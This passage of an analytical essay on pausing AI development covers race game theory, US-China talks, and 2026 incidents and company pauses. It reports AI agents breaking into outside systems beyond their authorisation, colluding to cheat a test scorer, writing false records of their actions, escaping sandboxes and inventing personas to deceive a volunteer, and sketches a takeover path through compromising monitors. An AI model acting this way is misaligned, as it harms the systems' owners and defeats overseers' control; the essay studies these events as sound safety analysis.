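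On the other hand, the model leaves out inspectors, who would make cheating less attractive. Suppose the rival has some chance of catching a cheat early enough to rejoin the race on level terms. A cheat caught in time gets 0.28 instead of 0.57. Even at C = 1, where the game was a prisoner's dilemma, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time exceeds about 24 per cent. Inspectors could therefore miss some violations and still deter cheating, as long as they found enough of them before the cheat had won.

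Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, of which the most important is probably the assumption that both states agree about C. If one state puts it at 3 and the other at 1, the less worried state races whatever the other does, and the more worried one then does better to race as well. They also expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more than two states. The treaty tries to address this by having the United States and China pressure all other states, but those two must agree first.

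The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. A president facing an election may care more about next year's economy than about a catastrophe in ten years, and companies that would lose money from a halt can lobby against it. Countries in the model choose only once, whereas real governments can watch each other and change course. The model assumes that the loser stops trying once another country wins, but a real loser might go on to build its own superintelligence and create a second risk of disaster.

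Finally, Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe C is high. Their evidence includes the open letters, opinion polls, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence is dated, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. It also mostly shows what scientists and voters think, while the game depends on what Trump and Xi Jinping believe.

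### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Since September 2026, the US and Chinese governments have talked about AI more than before, but they have not agreed to limit its development. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations that month, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. A few days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

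According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The dialogue is therefore about AI in general, and its title does not mean that either government is discussing a ban on machines that outperform humans at everything.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its aims on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

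The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it limits how armies use AI and does not stop anyone from building a more capable system.

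Compliance would also be hard to check. As Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. An observer can count missiles by satellite but cannot see whether an officer or a program chose the target.

The Chinese accounts are compatible with Bessent's but less specific. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The official Chinese summary included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

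These agreements do resemble the beginning of the staged route that Scher and colleagues propose, which starts with openness and confidence-building and works up to the full treaty. Comparing safety tests might also bring the two governments' estimates of C closer together, which a shared pause depends on. But allowing Chinese inspectors into Californian data centres, and American inspectors into Chinese ones, would be a far larger step.

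American leaders' statements fit the race better than the pause. After the summit, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), which in the model means that W is close to 1. He also said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Bessent said the United States had to stay ahead because its laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Leaders have reasons to sound tougher than they are before a negotiation, so these remarks are weak evidence of what they would accept. Actions are better evidence, and the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

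Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business was tariffs.

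## The incidents of 2026 and the evidence for the fear

How much a government would give up to halt AI depends on how much harm it expects without a halt. Until 2026, estimates of that harm rested mostly on argument and laboratory experiments. Then two AI companies and a government laboratory reported that AI agents had acted against real people's computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, running programs and reading the results, without a person approving each step. The harm in these reports is small compared with the enormous harm people fear, so how strongly the reports support that fear depends on the reasoning that connects the two.

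### Where the agents went

The largest case began as a test of hacking skill at OpenAI. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online. From 11 to 13 July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained a limited amount of private data there, and by 19 July they had also taken full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

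METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Greenblatt (2026) summarised the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack, most often to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to cheat on every task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the attack gained them nothing. METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess how far the breach went or how good OpenAI's safeguards were, so the public has only OpenAI's word on those points.

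None of this suggests that the agents wanted to hurt anyone. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But ignorance doesn't explain their behaviour either, since some agents noted that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised and carried on. Others refused to take part for the same reason.

The news led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration made this false, so they mostly assumed that the real computers were part of the exercise. An older model, Opus 4.7, eventually recognised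 in all four of its runs that its target was real, but this never led it to stop. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model worked out that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic has an interest in reaching that conclusion. The Opus runs don't fit it very well, because the model had stopped believing that its target was simulated, although it assumed the real company was somehow part of the challenge.

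The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported a more worrying case because it involved deceiving people. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and leaving the developers' filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst, an agent invented several people to pressure a real volunteer into accepting harmful code. The volunteer refused, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. A mistake in the instructions had led some agents to think the task had no legitimate solution, but others misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. AISI found no resulting harm, and it doesn't know when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

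AISI found attempted break-ins in about 8 per cent of its runs, in which it had deliberately left internet access open. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins and found them in about one in 23,500 runs. Neither figure is a good guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

The Australian case comes closest to ordinary use because the agent was researching medical spending for OpenAI, not taking a hacking test. It was, however, an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June, Canberra time, after another agency's site had refused it non-public data, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In a notice to the government, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI said that the agent had read parts of internal files and settings, and that the company had found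 no evidence of access to patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Turing put this kind of fear down to wounded pride, which hardly explains why OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot".

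### From a breach to a loss of control

Stuart Russell went further in November, saying that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reported. According to the article, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents, and some of its staff had seen early signs in May. But it was able to stop them once the right people knew what was happening, so this was more a failure of supervision than the kind of loss of control that leads people to ask for a halt.

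The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and over a hundred experts helped to write, came out in February, before any of these events. It concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control but were improving at relevant skills, such as working for long periods without help. It also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests less reliable. The experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control is. To cause one, an AI system would need the ability to escape control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity. The 2026 incidents are good evidence of the tendency, at least when a task is hard and restraints are weak, and of opportunities inside the companies. They are much weaker evidence that a system could evade people who are looking for it.

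Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has described how the remaining distance might be covered. In Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal view, the steps are roughly these:

1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running.
2. They compromise the systems that are supposed to detect it.
3. They draw in newer and more capable models as the company builds them.
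4. The company hands more of its work to these models, until they control how it develops AI.
5. Governments and armies come to depend on the same models, which could then seize power by force.

The investigators saw things that resemble the beginning of this. Agents cooperated on a large scale, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. But these were small, obvious attempts to fool the scorer, and Cotra says the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. Everything from the third step on is inference. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months. She also says the attack feels more than halfway to a takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier, though nobody has a scale for checking that.

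If the five steps were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance, the whole sequence would have about a 3 per cent chance. At 80 per cent each, it would have about a 33 per cent chance. But the steps aren't independent. Agents that had disabled the company's monitoring would find the remaining steps easier, so multiplying the separate guesses probably gives too low a figure.

The usual explanation for why a program looking for a good test score would try to run a company is that access, information and computing power help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Such intermediate goals are the "subsidiary intentions" that Arthur Samuel thought harmless in 1960. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own task and began collecting whatever might be useful to the group. It is reasonable to expect the same of a stronger system with a longer task,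 unless better training removes the tendency. Anthropic's newest model did stop by itself, but that was a single run.

### What experts estimate

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest of the well-known surveys, which 2,778 researchers answered in late 2023. The group had written to people who published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, and about 15 per cent replied. The wording of the questions varied between groups of respondents. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events.

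| Who answered | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Will AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers | Will it do so because people cannot control it? | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers | Will it do so within 100 years? | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.38% |

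Estimates varied widely within each group. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. A disaster caused by loss of control cannot be more likely than an AI disaster of any kind, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high, which suggests that the respondents had not worked the problem out.

Premise two is about expected harm, however, and a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction in a world of 8.2 billion people still means about 31 million expected deaths. Nobody knows the probability to within a factor of ten, but that doesn't make it negligible. The people who gave the lowest median were the best forecasters of other things, but they were not experts on AI, and nobody has shown that skill at predicting next year's elections extends to predicting extinction by 2100.

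Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Perhaps knowing about them makes people worry, or worried people read more about the subject. All three surveys came before the incidents of 2026.

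### The case for doubt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed sceptical case in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, will change society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. In their view, a business won't put an AI system in charge of anything important until it has behaved well in less important work, so bad tendencies should show up early. Ordinary engineering, such as giving each program only the access it needs and monitoring what it does, can then limit the damage. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and would rather make society resilient than restrict who can build AI.

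The incidents support much of this. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs for signs of misbehaviour, but not these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in place by late August, after the attack, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran under the instructions and controls of its public products. On this reading, the remedy is better monitoring and wider use of the safeguards companies already have.

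But the distinction between capability and power looks less secure than it did in 2025, because the agents took access that nobody had given them. They did this inside a developer's own systems, before customers or regulators could have noticed bad behaviour. The safeguards were switched off at the time, and companies in a race can be expected to repeat this sort of mistake.

The less likely the incidents would be if the fear were wrong, the more they should move a sceptic. Suppose he puts the chance that much stronger AI would escape control at 5 per cent, and thinks such incidents had a 90 per cent chance of happening if the fear is right. If he also gives them a 60 per cent chance if it is wrong, because badly guarded software often misbehaves, his estimate should rise to about 7 per cent. If he gives them only a 10 per cent chance in that case, it should rise to about 32 per cent. Many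 people disagree about the incidents because they started with different expectations.

Yann LeCun gives two reasons to worry less about AI, and he may be right about both, but neither ruled out what the agents at OpenAI did. He thinks that systems built on language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because they don't understand the physical world. He wrote in 2024 that before worrying about controlling machines much smarter than people, we should have some hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and attributes that wish in humans to evolution. The agents discovered unknown security flaws without understanding the physical world as well as a cat does, and they took control of other people's computers with no apparent wish to dominate anyone.

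Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, thinks extinction is very unlikely but worries about unreliable systems with too much access to the world. That worry fits the incident in which 700 agents attacked a company because they misunderstood how their test was marked. Marcus signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so someone can doubt superintelligence and still support slowing down.

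Doubters can also point to a long record of failed prophecies. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and they did not. OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of any. This record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, especially ones with dates. It is weaker evidence against a claim that extinction has a 5 per cent chance, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction. We can only learn from smaller disasters, and people prevented some of those by acting on the warnings.

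### Accidents as warnings

If people won't support a halt until they have seen harm, accidents might be useful. Some philosophers have concluded that preventing them could be a mistake.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue from the example of a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. Chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further, and it would be kinder to refuse. In the same way, they argue:

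1. AI will fail badly at some point.
2. The more powerful it is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

So people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers present this conclusion as a puzzle and challenge readers to say which premise is false. One answer is that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. The philosophers doubt this, because safety has to be nearly perfect while damage needs no precision, and because every safeguard depends on fallible people. Another answer is that people can limit the damage when a failure comes, or learn enough from it to prevent the next one.

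The weakest premise is that failure is certain. If people can stop building more powerful systems, safety measures may protect them until they do. The argument also depends on what counts as failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne suggest counting only events that directly kill at least 10,000 people, and by that standard AI had not failed by the end of 2026.

In another paper, "AI Survival Stories", Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggest that preventing small accidents may leave the public complacent and so make a ban on dangerous AI research less likely. They say it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

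In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred of the University of Oslo accept the aim but reject the method. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. Companies will present a small accident as a glitch they can fix, and a very large one may come too late. Dangerous systems might also behave well until they are strong enough to win, in which case there would be no warning.

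The events of 2026 support the second objection. Anthropic described its own cases as mainly operational, and the Hugging Face attack led companies to pause some of their work, but no government banned anything. The third objection has not come true yet, because warnings arrived. Cotra isn't sure there will be another warning as clear, because later agents may hide what they did and companies may hide the problem.

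Warnings also have to reach the public. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold, a security company that sells protection against such incidents, counted 59 public ones. The median incident was disclosed 70 days after its first action, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September.

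Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on unemployment. If AI replaced workers fast enough, they argue, unions and small businesses might unite across borders and force governments to ban frontier research. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch, and society generally allows firms to replace workers with machines. But the job losses have to happen quickly, since gradual losses give politicians time to make concessions and lead workers to blame themselves. So for a while, campaigners might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects.

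The two philosophers admit that this is "ethically dubious". Mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, make war more likely, and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Campaigners would also lose the workers' trust if workers learned that they had helped to cause the job losses, and publishing the plan has made that more likely.

The plan also depends on timing. Sterri and Skjelbred expect mass automation to come before the greatest danger, because investors will only pay for stronger models if earlier ones make money. But the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so it could do harm without first replacing any workers.

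## The 2026 slowdown: calls and pauses inside the AI companies

Until 2026, most calls for a halt came from people who did not build frontier models. On 28 July, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work that summer, which no company had done in response to the 2023 letter. These stops are the most direct evidence so far on whether people can bring about a halt, although neither company's leaders wanted a halt.

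### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier" is a few sentences long, and the blogger Zvi reproduced it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

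The letter's signatories were asking for preparation. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly reported that they called for neither a stop nor a pause. Hadas Gold wrote for CNN that they had urged the government to slow AI development, which goes further than the letter does. Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* described the tools as a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary.

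The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324 a few days later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Musk's xAI was the only large American developer missing. Zvi quotes an early count of 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8 per cent of the people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 at Google (1.9 per cent). Most employees had not signed, but a much larger share of the best-known researchers had.

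Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed their employees' letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore weaker evidence of alarm than if the signatories had defied their managers, but the endorsements show that the alarm extended to the companies' leaders.

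The signatories disagreed about what they would do with the tools. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball had found the 2025 superintelligence statement too vague to turn into policy. He had since joined OpenAI, and he signed this one. He did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it.

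Zvi considers this breadth the letter's great strength, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether it is time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it "softpedaling". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring.

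Both are probably right. Soares's version would have been more candid and would have attracted far fewer signatures. But under the weak wording, a government could do everything the signatories asked by funding some research on verification, without ever slowing anything down.

### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

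He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, the kind of continuing access its own employees have. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess how models behave during training as well as afterwards.
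2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support because of competition law.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only Anthropic made a binding commitment, and it covered only the first step. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators' access was permanent.

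Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious extent, so looking for signs of these dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks current models are an "almost endless gold mine" of evidence about these dangers, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

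This is close to Nora Belrose's 2023 argument that alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on strong models. But that reasoning can justify putting off a slowdown every year, since next year's models will always be more instructive. Amodei has to answer that the models are now dangerous enough to study and nearly too dangerous to build, which leaves a short period when slowing down is most useful. The Hugging Face attack supports the claim that they are dangerous enough to study, but whether they are nearly too dangerous to build depends on his forecast.

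In November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely.

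Zvi replied in December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complaining that Amodei asserts the last of these reasons without arguing for it. The first reason works only against a pause that leaves China out. Zvi wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone who matters, and if not, to admit that his real objections are the other two. That is a fair request, because "infeasible and undesirable" covers both premise three (people can bring a halt about) and premise four (a halt is worth its downsides), and the answer would show which one Amodei rejects.

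### How pacing differs from a halt

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A pause stops progress for a while, and a prohibition caps it. Under pacing, developers still build the same machines but take longer to do so.

How much later is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that at the present speed AI would reach a critical level in N years, and that developers proceed at a fraction k of that speed. The delay is then

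N(1/k − 1) years.

If the critical level is one year away at the present speed, developers have to work at half speed to gain one extra year, and at a third to gain two. Working at nine-tenths speed gains only 41 days. If the critical level is three years away, three-quarters speed is enough to gain one extra year. Developers therefore have to come closer to a pause the nearer the danger is. Amodei forecasts serious damage in six to twelve months, which is hard to reconcile with his assurance that progress under pacing "will still seem fast".

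Pacing AI development would also require a way to measure its speed. Regulators can count FLOP or the months between releases, but better methods can raise capability while both stay the same. Vagueness is therefore a more serious objection to pacing than it was to the 2023 letter, which at least had GPT-4 as a reference point. A possible remedy is to tie restraint to test results. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme, would have developers stop together when evaluations find dangerous capabilities. In a survey it cites, 93 per cent of 51 experts thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A failed test is much easier to act on than a measure of speed, as long as the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises the test.

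The embedded evaluators are the most definite part of the plan, and they had begun work at Anthropic by November. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. David Karpf, who studies and often criticises technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the comparison fails, since bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who depends on the company's invitation can report a broken promise but cannot punish the company for it.

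Zvi adds that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets, though he welcomes the access they did give. He expects that a company could satisfy the letter of a risk-assessment law while hiding what matters, so audits would also need some means of enforcement.

### How other leaders answered

Altman wrote that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier, and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Musk's first reply was "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the full plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Limiting release in this way would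 not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg, who trusts competition and liability to keep companies careful, did not see the need.

President Trump refused. Alberto quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Altman replying that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of AI governance. It had some grounds for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei combined his call with support for tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He wants to keep China behind until the third step and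 then have its cooperation, which Beijing would find hard to accept.

So the heads of the companies mostly supported pacing, while the two governments that could enforce it did not.

### What the companies stopped

These are the main halts of the summer and autumn. RL stands for reinforcement learning, the training that gives models much of their ability to act as agents.

| Company | What it stopped | Trigger | How long, and what ended it |
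|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | Work resumed case by case, under new controls |
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | The attack, and signs that its coming model Astra was dangerous at hacking | Two weeks, while it secured its research systems and extended monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place |
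| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and its release | The same signs about Astra | From 7 August until OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient, by 1 September |
| Anthropic | External hacking tests and its riskier RL environments | Came after it found break-ins during its own tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days, while it looked for escape routes and closed them |
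| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Shelved in September |

Anthropic described its stops in a post of 31 August, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. OpenAI gave a fuller account of its summer changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and said they brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Forkast reported that on the same day Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Axios had suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI might be the first frontier company to slow one of its models because of its hacking ability.

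OpenAI used the time to begin isolating risky programs from the internet and from each other, so that a break-in to one would not give access to the rest. It also required closer monitoring of RL training and of tests in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

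OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computation as the work being monitored. With a fixed amount of computation, a company would therefore get about 83 per cent as much work done as it would without monitoring. This slowdown is closer to what Amodei means by pacing than the two-week stop is, because it continues after training restarts.

Some evidence suggests that the models improved too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face attack. Researchers gave models very difficult hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests when OpenAI left its usual safeguards off, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a model that avoided the targets only because it recognised them as bait would get the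 same perfect score as one that would also avoid real targets.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped again. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* calls this the company's second pause in three months and also links it to news that its agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites.

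This time OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded in several ways. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement that agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI found no route that the agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, and it repaired the faults before resuming training on 1 October. One fault was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, so the exercise also helped people outside the company.

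OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had published findings the day before. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the two groups had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Outsiders therefore knew something about the problem but could not control when training resumed.

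### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's reason was the race objection. It argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, the world could end up less safe because the least careful developers would set the pace.

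This is a good argument against a long pause by a single company, but a much weaker one against a short pause. OpenAI stopped RL training of its latest models for two weeks without waiting for anyone else, and still planned to release Astra soon afterwards. Anthropic could have kept a promise to stop for a few weeks while dropping its promise to stop indefinitely.

The old pledge was also useful in a way that later behaviour cannot be. When a company promises in advance to stop at a known point, its staff and the public can hold it to that promise, and rivals have some reason to expect it to keep its side of an agreement. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But only Anthropic would judge whether that condition had been met, and Zvi doubts that its leaders would notice in time.

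An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as saying it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This matches the middle case of the race model, in which a player will keep to a shared pause but will not pause alone. The position makes a shared pause possible but does not bring it any closer, since every company can hold it while they all keep developing AI.

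### Who profits from going slower

Critics soon pointed out that Amodei was in a strong position when he asked for restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition. The company had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale and concluded that the industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself.

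The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* is harsher, calling Amodei's fears convenient because they "crush his competition". Economists call it regulatory capture when companies influence the rules meant to restrain them, often so that newcomers cannot afford to comply. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing.

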